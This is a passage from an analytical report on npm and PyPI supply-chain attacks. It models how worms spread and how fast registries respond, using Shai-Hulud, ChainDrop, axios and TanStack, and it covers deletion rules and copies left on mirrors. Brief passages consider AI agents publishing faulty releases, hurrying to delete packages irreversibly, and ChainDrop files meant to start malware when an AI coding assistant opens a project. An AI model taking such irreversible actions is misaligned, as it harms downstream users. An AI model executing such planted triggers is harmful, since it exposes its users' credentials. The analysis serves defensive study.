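Epidemiologists use the same letter for the number of people whom one patient infects. If R is above 1, each round of infections is larger than the one before and the outbreak grows. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out, after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R) packages for each one infected at the start. Setting R to 1 and solving for T gives the critical response time:

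critical T = 1 / (r × u × q × k)

If the registry withdraws infected releases faster than this, the worm cannot keep growing. In these formulas, r should be the value for a typical package that the worm reaches, which may have far fewer users than the package where the worm started.

An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive the outcome is to the registry's response time. Suppose a typical infected package gets two installs a minute (about 20,000 a week), a quarter of them unpinned. Suppose also that one installing machine in a hundred holds a usable credential, and that each credential gives access to ten packages. Every minute of exposure then produces 2 × 0.25 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.05 newly infected packages, so the critical response time is 20 minutes. If the registry takes an hour to respond, R is 3, and one infected package leads to 3 more, then 9, 27 and 81. If it takes ten minutes,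 R is 0.5, and the average outbreak ends at two packages, including the first.

Halving u, q or k doubles the time the registry has to respond. A rule that makes stolen tokens useless for publishing can therefore help as much as a much faster security team. Coding agents could shorten that time, since they may install packages often, sometimes on computers that hold publishing credentials.

If a worm infected a very popular package, no registry could prevent its initial spread just by responding quickly. At LiteLLM's rate of 780 bad downloads a minute, and with the same invented values of q and k, the worm would reach 78 new packages a minute, so the critical response time would be under one second. Whether the outbreak continued would then depend on the less popular packages it infected next.

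The model leaves out several things that slow a worm down. Build machines at one company often share a credential, so stealing it from a second machine gives the worm no new access. As the worm spreads, it also has fewer uninfected packages left to reach, an effect called saturation. Both effects lower R during an outbreak, even if the registry responds no faster. The model also treats every package as average, but real packages vary widely.

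A release that an agent breaks by mistake doesn't search for credentials or publish anything, so its R is zero and the installs formula alone is enough to estimate its spread.

### Shai-Hulud in September and November 2025

Shai-Hulud was one of the first worms to spread through npm. UpGuard, a security company, dates the first infected package to about 17:58 UTC on September 14, 2025, and says researchers had confirmed at least 187 infected packages by September 16. Centripetal's *NPM Compromises Expose Critical Weakness in the Software Supply Chain* reports more than 40 compromised developer accounts and over 700 malicious versions.

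GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) credits "timely action" by GitHub and maintainers with preventing an endless stream of attacks. This is plausible because GitHub learned of the worm on the day it appeared, but GitHub is describing its own work. UpGuard offers another possible reason for the slowdown, involving the address where the worm sent stolen data. Two days of totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

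The November outbreak is better documented. The timeline for November 24 in *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (Fortuna, 2025) starts at 03:16 UTC with 36 packages from AsyncAPI, an open-source project. Packages from the analytics company PostHog followed about 55 minutes later, and packages from Postman, which makes tools for developers, about an hour after that. *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (Datadog Security Labs, 2025) found no newly infected release after 18:00 UTC that day, so the registry phase of the outbreak lasted about 15 hours.

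Datadog's total is 796 packages and 1,092 versions. CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack* reported an earlier count of 492 packages by Aikido. Datadog's total is higher partly because it came later, and partly because Datadog merged the lists of seven security companies, each of which had found packages that others had missed.

The worm's self-replication accounts for only part of the early growth. PostHog later explained that attackers had stolen its npm token through a malicious code change, and Datadog considers this one of several likely starting points. If the attackers planted the worm in some of the first packages, counting those packages as infected by the worm's own spread overestimates R.

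Dividing 796 packages by the 12,000 infected machines Wiz reported gives about 0.07 new packages per machine, a rough estimate of q × k. Datadog found the worm would infect up to 100 packages per token. If it infected ten per token on average, about one machine in 150 held a usable credential.

The same totals cannot show whether R was ever above 1, though the order and timing of the infections could. The totals give about 15 infected machines per package, and 15 × 0.07 is close to 1, as it would be for any outbreak that had ended. Nearly every infected package was infected through another package, so the average number of packages that each one infected over the whole outbreak must be just below 1.

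Packages also varied widely around this average. In Wiz's data, one release each of @postman/tunnel-agent and @asyncapi/specs together caused more than 60% of infections. Out of 12,000 machines, that is about 3,600 for each of these two packages and about six for each of the others. If q × k was the same for every package, the two had an R of roughly 240 and the rest an R of about 0.4. These figures are crude, since Wiz made the two counts on different dates, but they suggest that most infected packages infected no others. Wiz concludes that hindering a few packages can greatly reduce an outbreak.

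Infections continued after npm withdrew the packages. Wiz recorded 100 to 200 new repositories of stolen data a day for another month, mostly because an infected code-editor extension remained on developers' machines. The formula's T ends when the registry stops serving a release, so the formula doesn't count these later infections.

### ChainDrop hour by hour

On August 4, 2026, an attacker who had taken over the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer added a worm to the project, and the project's release automation published it. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) includes a timeline from the security company StepSecurity, with the number of packages in each batch. The running totals below are sums of those batches. They are approximate because a large batch may have taken some minutes to upload.

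| Time (UTC) | Newly infected packages | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 09:35 | keyv, in release 6.0.0 | 1 |
| 09:38 | The first package from another publisher | 2 |
| 10:09–10:14 | Nine more from keyv's maintainer and one from @hubsync | 12 |
| 10:19 | 42 from @ornikar | 54 |
| 10:28–10:37 | One more from keyv's maintainer and nine from three organisations | 64 |
| 10:39 | 78 from @onereach and 74 from @or-sdk | 216 |
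| By 13:20 | 228 others, including 141 from @servicetitan | 444 |

Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) independently gives matching times for the eleven packages that belonged to keyv's maintainer. The attacker published those through the maintainer's own projects. The worm published the other 433, the first just over three minutes after keyv 6.0.0.

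The total rose in jumps, whereas the model's average values would give a smooth curve. Each large jump came when the worm found a credential that reached many packages at once. @onereach and @or-sdk appeared in the same minute, so one credential may have reached all 152 of their packages. The five largest groups made up 84% of the worm's 433 packages. An earlier worm, which followed the Trivy attack in March 2026, had a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise* (Eriksen, 2026) lists 28 packages from one publisher, 16 from another and three single ones.

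Because k varies so much, how far an outbreak spreads may depend on a few machines. Likhith counts at least a dozen unrelated organisations among the victims, an average of at most 36 packages each. Relatively few thefts could have produced the whole second wave. If one build machine at ServiceTitan had held no usable token, the final count might have been nearly a third lower.

Growth slowed after npm began withdrawing releases at 10:39. The total had risen from one to 216 in about an hour, but it then took up to 2 hours and 41 minutes to double. Faster withdrawals would lower R in this way, but so would chance differences in which credentials the worm found.

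Exposure times also varied widely within the same attack. npm removed the bad release of cacheable-request about 28 minutes after its upload, while an older release of keyv became the default again after about 100 minutes. Infected releases from Picsart and Deliveroo were still the newest available at 18:10, more than seven hours after they appeared. If few people used those packages, the delay may have mattered little, since r and T count equally in the formula.

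Datadog found that the worm could publish with a stolen npm token only if the token had write access to packages and could bypass two-factor authentication. Many tokens would not meet both conditions, which lowers q. In early 2027, GitHub plans to stop tokens that do meet them from publishing directly, which would lower q much further for a worm that worked the same way.

### How many machines ChainDrop reached

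News reports described ChainDrop by the combined downloads of its packages, about two billion a month. That figure is a poor guide to how many people installed the infected releases. keyv's downloads include all its older versions, and a project with npm's default range for version 5 would not accept the infected release, 6.0.0. The infected releases of flat-cache and file-entry-cache were numbered like ordinary bug fixes, 6.1.24 and 11.1.6, so they could be installed automatically only in projects that already used those version lines.

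Likhith searched about 44,000 public build runs from an eight-hour period for connections to the attacker's server and found fifteen. Five were StepSecurity's own tests, and the other ten came from Backstage, an open-source tool for building developer websites. Backstage had a lockfile, but it didn't cover the new application that its tests created each time, so they installed the newest versions of everything.

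The Backstage runs also show why q matters. The malware ran, but the affected jobs had no stored secrets, only a temporary GitHub token that expired when each job finished. Likhith found no evidence that the project lost credentials, and these installs apparently led to no further infected packages.

Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw the ChainDrop worm run in ten environments and found 453 public repositories that matched its method of storing stolen data. Wiz had captured over 25,000 such repositories on the first day of the November outbreak. These counts exaggerate the difference in spread, because ChainDrop sent stolen data to the attacker's own server and used GitHub only as a fallback. Still, the activity researchers could observe suggests that a worm can infect hundreds of packages while running on fairly few machines.

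ChainDrop could also spread in a way the formula does not cover, by adding files to a project's source code. These files started the malware when someone opened the project in a code editor or began a session with an AI coding assistant there. Marinho points out that the malware could therefore start even when a security engineer or an AI agent opened the project only to investigate it. In the sample Unit 42 examined, the editor method worked, but the assistant method failed because the malware had put a file in the wrong place.

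### Why the counts of ChainDrop differ

Counts of the packages affected by ChainDrop range from about 400 to more than 1,300. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* uses the higher figure, but its text quotes Aikido's finding of 868 packages "across 1381 versions". The headline seems to count versions as packages. *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)*, an advisory from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, correctly reports more than 1,300 package versions.

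The remaining discrepancy is between Aikido's count of 868 packages and StepSecurity's count of 444. Timing doesn't explain it. Cyber Security News (2026) dates Aikido's count to 13:20 Central European Summer Time (11:20 UTC), two hours before StepSecurity's period ended at 13:20 UTC. Because both clock times are 13:20, one may have the wrong time zone label, but even two counts from the same moment should not differ by a factor of two.

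StepSecurity counted more versions than Aikido, 2,212 to 1,381. Likhith explains that the worm often released infected copies of a package's whole version history, so one package could add dozens of versions to the total. This accounts for StepSecurity's average of five versions per package, compared with fewer than two in Aikido's count, but not for Aikido's higher package count.

Aikido later reported a running total of more than 1,280 packages. Other analyses were closer to StepSecurity's figure. Microsoft and Unit 42 each reported more than 400 packages, and Integrity360, a security services company, reported 452 packages and 2,251 versions. The lower figure has more support and a breakdown by publisher that adds up, so it is better to use until someone reconciles the lists.

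The relevant count for estimating R is the number of packages, because k counts packages. The number of versions affects u. An infected release on an old version line can reach projects whose version ranges exclude the newest line, so a worm that publishes infected releases across a package's older version lines may get more installs from that package in the same time.

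## How quickly bad releases are found and withdrawn

Exposure time, T in the installs formula, is the sum of three delays: the time it takes someone to notice that a release is bad, the time it takes someone to tell the registry, and the time it takes the registry to stop serving the release. Different people control each delay, so shortening one may do little to reduce the total.

### Who acts at each step

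Security companies often notice a bad release first, because several of them automatically examine new releases within minutes of upload. Users notice when something on their machine behaves strangely after an update, and they tend to complain on the project's issue tracker, which the registry's staff may not be watching.

Any logged-in user can report malware to PyPI with a button on a project's page, and selected researchers, whom PyPI calls observers, can send reports from their own software. Between March and August 2024, PyPI received 498 reports through the button and 403 through the observers' channel (PyPI, 2024).

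An administrator then decides whether the report is right. PyPI resolved over 90% of cases within 24 hours, and over 95% of those took less than a minute to handle. Nearly all of the delay was time spent waiting for someone to open the report. A person on duty at night or an automatic rule could save hours, much more than the seconds a faster analyst would save.

### PyPI's automatic quarantine

PyPI used to deal with malware mainly by deleting the whole project, which it could rarely undo. In August 2024 it began using quarantine instead. According to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024), the owner of a quarantined project can't change it, but an administrator can restore it intact. Administrators can also quarantine a project from a phone, which helps at night and at weekends.

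PyPI's administrators quarantined about 140 projects in the first months and lifted the quarantine on only one, whose owner had broken PyPI's rules by disguising the code. This record suggested that PyPI could safely act sooner. In December 2024 it proposed quarantining a project automatically after reports from two observers, or from one observer and one ordinary user. Reports from ordinary users alone would not trigger a quarantine, so a group of them could not use the rule to take down a project they disliked.

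A version of this system was working by March 2026, when the attackers who had poisoned LiteLLM also uploaded bad releases of telnyx, another popular Python library. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and the automatic quarantine followed 1 hour and 57 minutes later, for a total exposure of 3 hours and 42 minutes.

The automatic response to telnyx was slower than the response to LiteLLM, which PyPI quarantined 1 hour and 12 minutes after the first report. The number of reports may explain the difference. Thirteen users reported LiteLLM. Automatic quarantine doesn't require waiting for an administrator, but it still requires enough reports, and if the rule resembles the 2024 proposal, telnyx stayed available until a second credible user reported it.

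The 2024 form of PyPI's quarantine also blocks every release of a project, including the good ones. PyPI accepted this because most malware arrives as a new project with a single release. If attackers take over a popular library, quarantine interrupts everyone who installs any version of it. A false alarm does the most harm when the package is popular, which is also when a quick response matters most.

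### The axios attack of March 2026

On March 31, 2026, an attacker published two malicious releases of axios, an npm package that JavaScript programs use to send requests to web servers. The package has between 70 million and 100 million downloads a week, depending on the source. Microsoft (2026) attributes the attack to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group.

*Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces much of the lead maintainer's post-mortem. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing imitation of its Slack workspace, and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer installed what looked like a missing software component, which gave the attackers control of the computer and, through it, the maintainer's npm account.

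The poisoned axios releases contained no malware, but they listed a second package, plain-crypto-js, as a dependency, and that package did. The attackers first uploaded a harmless version of plain-crypto-js, a copy of a well-known library. *Axios compromised* (Meenakshi S L and Raj, 2026) concludes that this was meant to give the package a history, so that scanners would not treat it as brand new. The attackers uploaded a malicious version 18 hours later.

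The upload and detection times below for plain-crypto-js come from Socket's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026), and the other times come from the post-mortem.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 30, 23:59 | The attackers upload the malicious plain-crypto-js |
| March 31, 00:05 | Socket's scanner flags it |
| 00:21 | The attackers publish axios 1.14.1 |
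| About 01:00 | They publish axios 0.30.4; outsiders first detect the attack on axios |
| 01:38 | An axios collaborator contacts npm |
| 03:15 | npm removes both axios releases |
| 03:29 | npm removes plain-crypto-js |

Socket's scanner flagged the dependency six and a half minutes after it was uploaded, and 16 minutes before the first malicious axios release was published. The time of the flag comes only from Socket, which sells the scanner, but other companies report the same upload time. Socket does not say whether or when it told npm. The flag could help Socket's customers, because its product blocks packages it considers malicious, but everyone else depended on npm to remove the package.

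If npm had blocked plain-crypto-js in those 16 minutes, anyone installing the new axios would have got an error message instead of malware. Blocking it would have done little harm even if the scanner had been wrong, because hardly anyone had a reason to use a package less than a day old. The attackers could have tried again under another name, and a registry can't treat every automated flag as proof. But a registry gains little by waiting for certainty before it blocks a package with no established users.

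The people who detected the attack on axios also had trouble warning the project. StepSecurity, another scanning company, reported it to the maintainers, but the attackers controlled the lead maintainer's GitHub account and used it to delete reports from the project's public tracker. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) lists two deleted reports by StepSecurity's Ashish Kurmi, from 02:19 and 02:32. His third report, from 03:00, was not deleted.

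A collaborator known as DigitalBrainJS had understood the problem earlier but could not remove the attackers, because the stolen account had higher permissions. DigitalBrainJS contacted npm directly. The releases stayed up for another 97 minutes, more than half of the 2 hours and 54 minutes that axios 1.14.1 was available. Neither the post-mortem nor Datadog explains what npm was doing in that time.

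People and build systems usually download axios 7,000 to 10,000 times a minute. If the unpinned share was between the 8% estimated for debug and chalk and the 46% for LiteLLM, there were about 54,000 to 440,000 bad downloads in those 97 minutes. In a test that Meenakshi S L and Raj describe, the malware contacted the attackers' server 1.1 seconds after the installation began.

Accounts of the removal time differ. Datadog Security Labs put it at about 03:40. Meenakshi S L and Raj give about 03:00 in their timeline, but their exposure times imply 03:51. Both wrote within a day of the attack, so the later post-mortem is probably more reliable. Installing axios could no longer bring in the malware once npm had blocked plain-crypto-js, at 03:25 or 03:29, so the exact removal time matters less.

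Programming errors by the attackers limited the damage. Datadog found that the Linux malware crashed in containers, where many build systems run, after sending only a list of files. The Windows malware never started its main function. The attack still reached beyond axios's direct users. Socket found two other npm packages that contained the same malware, probably because automated builds had picked it up while axios 1.14.1 was the newest version.

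### Nx and TanStack

Nx is a tool that helps programmers build large projects. On August 26, 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to upload bad releases of eight Nx packages, starting at 6:32 p.m. US Eastern time. According to McCarty's timeline in *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, a user raised the first alarm on GitHub at 8:30. The attackers published their last bad release of the main package at 8:37 and new bad releases of four related packages at 8:42.

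npm withdrew most of the releases at 10:44, after 4 hours and 12 minutes. But it did not remove two smaller packages, @nx/key and @nx/enterprise-cloud, until 6:20 the next morning, according to the copy of Nx's advisory in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx*. These two lasted 11 hours and 48 minutes, although they came from the same attack and everyone involved already knew about it. They were also the least used of the eight, with 105,000 and 7,000 downloads a week against 5.7 million for the main package. Popularity may explain the delay, or someone may simply have missed them because their version numbers differed from the others.

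In *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner wrote that the bad Nx releases lacked provenance, a signed record of which automated workflow produced a release. This helped the Nx team recognise them, but npm served them anyway because it does not require provenance. axios 1.14.1 had a similar flaw. The previous release had come from the project's trusted workflow, while the attackers published this one directly from an account whose email address had just changed. A program could have spotted the switch to direct publishing at upload without reading any code, but it would also have flagged every maintainer who legitimately published by hand.

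That check would not have caught the attack on TanStack, a family of packages for building websites. On May 11, 2026, a worm published 84 bad releases of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. The releases came from the project's own trusted release pipeline, according to SANS Internet Storm Center. Kurmi found them within 20 minutes, according to TanStack's post-mortem, reposted by traeai.

TanStack's maintainers knew about the problem and controlled their accounts, but they could not withdraw most of the releases. Root explains that npm doesn't let maintainers unpublish a package that other packages depend on. The maintainers could only deprecate the releases, which displays a warning but doesn't stop an installation. They did so within the hour, and npm removed the files "later that evening", according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*.

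### The times compared

The first alarm in this table is the earliest known report or public detection by an outsider. For PyPI packages it is a report to the registry, but alarms about the other packages may have reached the registry later. Times for Nx are measured from the first bad upload.

| Packages | Upload to first alarm | First alarm to withdrawal | Exposure time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
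| nx and five related packages, August 2025 | 1 h 58 min | 2 h 14 min | 4 h 12 min | McCarty; Fluid Attacks |
| @nx/key and @nx/enterprise-cloud, August 2025 | 1 h 58 min | 9 h 50 min | 11 h 48 min | McCarty; Fluid Attacks |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min | PyPI |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min | PyPI |
| axios 1.14.1, March 2026 | About 39 min | About 2 h 15 min | 2 h 54 min | Solar Designer |
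| TanStack, May 2026 | About 20 min | No firm time | No firm time | traeai; Rescana |

If someone had raised the alarm at the moment of upload and the response had still taken as long as it did, exposure time would have fallen by 52% for LiteLLM, 47% for telnyx and the main Nx package, and only 22% for axios. Better scanners alone therefore can't bring these times down to minutes.

### Why other packages stay up for months

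Older research found far longer times. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) found that malicious packages had been available for an average of 209 days, and a median of 67, before anyone publicly reported them. In the same year, Duan and colleagues found that a fifth of the malware they discovered had persisted for more than 400 days.

Some malicious packages stay available for a long time. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) describes MALFEX, a campaign in which one person appears to have published 12 npm packages since August 2023. Researchers have flagged eight as malicious. Some installed software that lets an attacker control a Windows computer remotely, and others led to a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Three were still available on October 7, 2026.

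One package, function-flag, accounts for 37,419 of the campaign's 40,767 downloads. It first appeared in July 2024, and its newest release had been available for 429 days when The Hacker News reported on it. Its downloads average fewer than 50 a day, and their total is what axios gets in about five minutes. Scanners and mirrors probably made some of them.

This difference in traffic helps explain why exposure times of hours and of years are both common. If the download rate was steady, LiteLLM had roughly 62,000 bad downloads before the first report. At function-flag's pace, that many would take more than three and a half years. A popular package soon reaches someone who notices odd behaviour and knows where to report it, but an obscure one may never reach such a person.

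Scanners don't depend on popularity in the same way, so PyPI could quarantine mlflow-ui within 18 minutes even though it had hardly any users. An obscure package may therefore disappear almost at once or last for a very long time, because if the scanners miss it at first, it has few users to catch it later.

Malicious packages can stay available after they are detected. In 2025, Socket reported 67 malicious npm packages from a North Korean campaign, with more than 17,000 downloads in total. When Socket published its findings, 27 of the packages were still available.

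### What the takedown figures leave out

PyPI handled 66% of its 2025 malware reports within four hours and 92% within 24 hours, and the slowest took four days. These times are counted from when a report arrives, so a malicious package that went unnoticed for two years would count as a one-hour case if PyPI removed it an hour after the first report.

The figures still help judge the registry's own part of the delay, which seems to have shortened. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) found that most responses took less than about eight hours. It left out seven cases that had taken more than 14 days, so it makes the earlier performance look somewhat better than it was.

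A more serious problem, selection bias, affects every figure for total exposure time. Nobody can record how long a bad package stayed up until somebody discovers that it is bad, so the data omit the packages that are hardest to detect, which are also the ones that last longest. For example, function-flag was missing from the statistics until researchers identified it.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose attackers upload 100 malicious packages on the same day. Registries remove 70 after one day and another 15 after 400 days, and nobody ever finds the last 15. A study one month after the upload would find that every known package had lasted one day. A study after two years would find a mean of 71 days and a median of one day. Both studies would leave out the 15 packages that nobody found.

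Recent attacks seem to be found faster because the slow cases among them have not come to light yet. The drop from 209 days in 2020 to a few hours in 2026 therefore doesn't measure how much registries have improved. The 2020 figure also covers a broad collection of malware, while the 2026 figure covers a few famous attacks on popular packages.

Researchers can find some of the missing cases by searching everything a registry currently serves, but this creates the opposite bias. In the invented example, a search on day 100 could find only the 30 packages still available, all at least 100 days old. It would miss the 70 the registry had removed quickly. Duan and colleagues looked for new malware in this way, so their figure for packages older than 400 days covers only packages still on the registries and overstates how long a typical malicious upload lasts.

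No one knows how many malicious packages go undetected. According to slides from a 2026 talk on Speaker Deck, PyPI gets more than 900 new projects a day and had more than 2,800 malware reports in a year, or about eight a day. That is fewer than one report for every hundred new projects, but these figures cover only malware that someone reported.

### Where an agent's release would fall

The cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest that malware published by an agent in a popular package will stay up for hours. The same malware published as a new package might last 18 minutes, as mlflow-ui did, or more than two years, as function-flag has.

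None of these figures cover honest mistakes by agents, so it is harder to estimate how quickly those would be found. A release with a bug that corrupts users' files need not contain disguised code or contact an unknown server. If the agent has legitimate publishing rights, the release also comes from the expected account and workflow. Scanners that look for signs of an attack would probably let it through, leaving users to discover the problem. They could do so within hours if the package is widely used, but a mistake in an obscure package, or in a function that few programs call, could remain for as long as the malware in MALFEX did.

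A mistaken release should be easier to withdraw than a malicious one, because nobody is deleting reports and the maintainer can help. That advantage depends on the agent's operator knowing what the agent has published. In the mlflow-ui case, Anthropic at first did not know. If other npm packages already depend on the faulty one, even a maintainer who notices the mistake at once may have to wait for npm to remove the release.

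## What removing a package undoes and what it leaves behind

A registry has an index that lists releases and a file store that holds their archives. An installer normally checks the index first, then downloads the file it points to. Most ways of withdrawing a release change only the index. Erasing a package completely takes more work. On crates.io, the Rust registry, staff remove the package from the database, the index and the file store, then clear the delivery network's cached copies, according to Rust Forge, a handbook for the people who run the Rust project.

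### What each kind of withdrawal changes

Registries use the same words for different things. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024), a proposal to limit deletion on PyPI, notes that RubyGems uses "yank" for what others call deletion. The table uses each word in its more common sense.

| Step | Someone installing for the first time | A project already fixed to that release | Mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
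| Deprecate (npm) | Gets it, with a warning | Gets it, with a warning | Keep it |
| Yank (PyPI, crates.io) or retract (Go) | Gets another release, unless they ask PyPI or Go for that exact version | Still gets it | Keep it |
| Quarantine (PyPI) | Gets an error for every release of the project | Usually gets an error | May keep copies they already have |
| Unpublish or delete | Gets another release or an error | Usually gets an error | May keep copies they already have |

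Yanking suits an honest mistake better than malware. PyPI's *Yanking* recommends it for releases that are broken, break compatibility or contain a security flaw, and projects that depend on the exact version can still install it. But if a project updated its lockfile while a malicious release was the newest one, yanking alone won't stop its build system from installing the malware again on every fresh machine. Cargo, Rust's package tool, also avoids yanked versions in new projects but still uses them where a lockfile names them.

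A maintainer can reverse a yank, and PyPI's administrators can lift a quarantine, but npm doesn't let anyone undo an unpublish. PyPI's administrators can sometimes reconstruct a deleted project, but the work is slow and they reserve it for catastrophes. An agent that hurries to delete a package after noticing a mistake may therefore take a second irreversible step.

### How much a publisher may remove

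PyPI gives owners the most freedom. They can delete a file, a release or a whole project at any time, however many people use it.

npm lets the owner unpublish a new package within 72 hours if no other package in the public registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single maintainer and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. axios passes 300 downloads in under three seconds. If a package doesn't qualify, npm recommends deprecating it. Nobody can ever reuse an unpublished version number, so a repaired release needs a new one.

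crates.io did not let users delete packages at all until it introduced similar rules, which Bieniek (2025), in *crates.io*, describes. An owner can delete a package within 72 hours of publishing it. An older package must have one owner, no dependents and fewer than 500 downloads for each month of its existence, or 12,000 in total after two years. These rules cover whole packages. For one bad version of an established package, the owner's remedy is to yank it, which leaves the file available for download.

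Maven Central, the main registry for Java, allows almost no removal. Sonatype, which runs the registry, does not change or remove components once they are public, according to its *Immutability of Published Components*, and it advises anyone who has published a bug to publish a fixed release. Sonatype's terms for publishers make exceptions for material that harms users or infringes someone's rights, and for requests from governments.

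Go's installer normally downloads code through a public proxy, which keeps its own copy of each version. Replying to Binet's *how to purge invalid tags from GOPROXY?* (2021), Jay Conrod wrote that a version usually can't be removed from the proxy, so that builds keep working if the original source disappears. The author can instead retract the version, which stops other people's tools from upgrading to it automatically. According to Go's documentation, retracted versions should remain available to projects that already use them. In an exchange with Carr in *"go-import" is great, we need "go-delete"* (2024), Sean Liao explained that the proxy's cached code can be removed, but not the recorded checksums, which are short file fingerprints used to detect changes.

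Package authors in Go and Maven usually correct a bad release by publishing another. A Go author announces a retraction in a new version of the package, and a Maven author fixes a bug with a new release. An operator who revokes an agent's publishing rights after a mistake will therefore need someone else to publish the correction.

On npm and crates.io, whether an owner may delete an older package depends partly on how many dependents and downloads it has. A bad release also spreads further when those numbers are higher. An owner can easily remove a package that nobody uses, but needs the registry's staff to remove one that thousands of projects rely on. The TanStack maintainers faced this restriction in May 2026.

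### Why registries restrict deletion

In March 2016, left-pad's developer removed the package from npm. Left-pad was a few lines of code that added characters to the start of a piece of text, and much larger packages depended on it, often indirectly. Builds failed around the world because installers could no longer find it.

npm changed its rules within days. According to InfoQ's *Npm Updates Policy on Removing Packages* (2016), publishers could still unpublish a version themselves during its first 24 hours. After that they had to ask npm's support staff, who would refuse if other packages depended on it. If an owner removed every version of a package, npm would put a placeholder under its name. npm later extended the period to 72 hours and, in January 2020, let owners of little-used older packages remove them without asking.

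PyPI did not follow, and several deletions have since broken other people's software. According to Woodruff and Challande, the maintainer of atomicwrites deleted the project in July 2022 to get rid of the "critical" label PyPI had given it, without realising that this would also delete every earlier release. The deletion broke projects including pytest, a popular testing tool, and PyPI's administrators had to restore the files by hand. The maintainers of codecov deleted their package in April 2023 and later recreated it with a single new release, but projects that required the old releases stayed broken. In June 2024, PySimpleGUI's maintainers changed its licence and deleted nearly all earlier releases, while people were downloading it about 25,000 times a day.

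An agent could easily make the same mistake as the atomicwrites maintainer, who was entitled to delete the package and meant no harm but misjudged how much the deletion would remove.

In *PEP 763*, Woodruff and Challande proposed a 72-hour limit on deletion for PyPI too, with exceptions for trial versions. They withdrew it in September 2025 after concluding that a formal Python proposal was not the right place to set PyPI's policy. The discussion also exposed a practical obstacle, since PyPI limits each project's storage and some projects delete old releases to make room for new ones.

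Deleting a PyPI project can also help an attacker, because once its owner deletes it, anyone else can register its name. *Lock the Ghost* (2026), from Austria's national computer emergency team, CERT.at, describes this happening to the package umap. PyPI routinely blocks the names of projects it removes as malware, but not those of projects that owners delete. An owner who only wants to stop maintaining a project can archive it instead. Under the Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers*, an archived project accepts no new uploads, but its releases stay available.

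If a registry forbids deleting packages that have dependents, anyone can block the deletion of someone else's package by declaring a dependency on it. In December 2023, a package called `everything`, which depended on every public npm package, blocked the deletion of all of them. Woodruff and Challande cite this incident as a reason for PyPI to prefer a time limit.

### Copies on mirrors

Copies of a release may remain on mirrors after the registry removes it. npm wrote in a support post last edited in 2020, *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, that several thousand mirrors copied each public package within two to three seconds. npm notifies the mirrors when it deletes something, but cannot make them delete their copies. It described removal after the first 24 hours as "entirely a cosmetic change".

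*An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined download records for 861 malicious packages. For 622 of them, about 72%, the time from public discovery to the last recorded download was longer than the time from release to discovery. The 72% figure has circulated widely, in more than one version. *PackageIntel* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the earlier study, repeats it as the share of malicious packages that remain on mirrors, which the 2023 study did not measure.

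The original 72% figure is also hard to interpret. It includes any package downloaded even once after discovery, so faster detection would raise it even if nothing else changed. The number of downloads after discovery is more useful. It exceeded 100 for 31% of the packages, though some of those downloads may have come from researchers and scanners.

Guo, Xu and colleagues searched 14 mirrors for 2,035 malicious packages. Tsinghua University's mirror held 82% of them, and Alibaba's held five. The high shares probably overstate how often mirrors keep malicious packages, because the researchers had collected part of their sample from these same mirrors. The difference between mirrors is more reliable and suggests that much depends on how each operator handles deletions. Some mirroring software does not copy deletions from the original registry.

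A second search, in May 2024, found 781 malicious packages on Tsinghua's mirror, 168 on Tencent's and 63 on three others. The mirror at Beijing Foreign Studies University had nine, compared with 1,638 in the earlier study. The two searches used different lists of packages, so the drop does not measure the improvement precisely, but its size suggests that the operator had removed old malware. According to Guo, Liu and colleagues, PyPI does not formally notify mirrors when it removes a package.

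Many package copies disappear or end up where researchers can't reach them, but a publisher can't count on that happening. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild*, combined existing malware collections with searches of 23 npm, PyPI and RubyGems mirrors, but still could not obtain the code for 14,589 of 23,730 malicious packages (61%).

### Files that PyPI keeps after deletion

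In the newest measurement, *Admin on Apache Org Exposed for 2.5 Years via Deleted PyPI Package*, Marshall (2026) found that PyPI's own file store still held files from deleted packages, available to anyone with their direct addresses. Marshall recovered 678,376 files from 150,868 deleted packages. PyPI replied that it erases stored files only when someone reports personal information in them, and that deletion has limited effect because mirrors continuously archive its packages.

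The Python Developer Tooling Handbook, citing a 2026 conference talk, reports that PyPI stores about 36 terabytes of files from deleted releases and abandoned uploads, as much as it stores for current packages.

Marshall's files contained 190 different passwords and keys that still worked, in 161 packages. That is about one deleted package in 940, but one key gave administrator access to the GitHub organisations of Apache, which maintains many widely used open-source projects, and Astronomer, a software company. The package containing it dated from April 2023. Both organisations cancelled the key within hours of hearing about it. Owners have little reason to search packages they have deleted for secrets, so keys like this one can go unnoticed for years.

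### Lockfiles and container images

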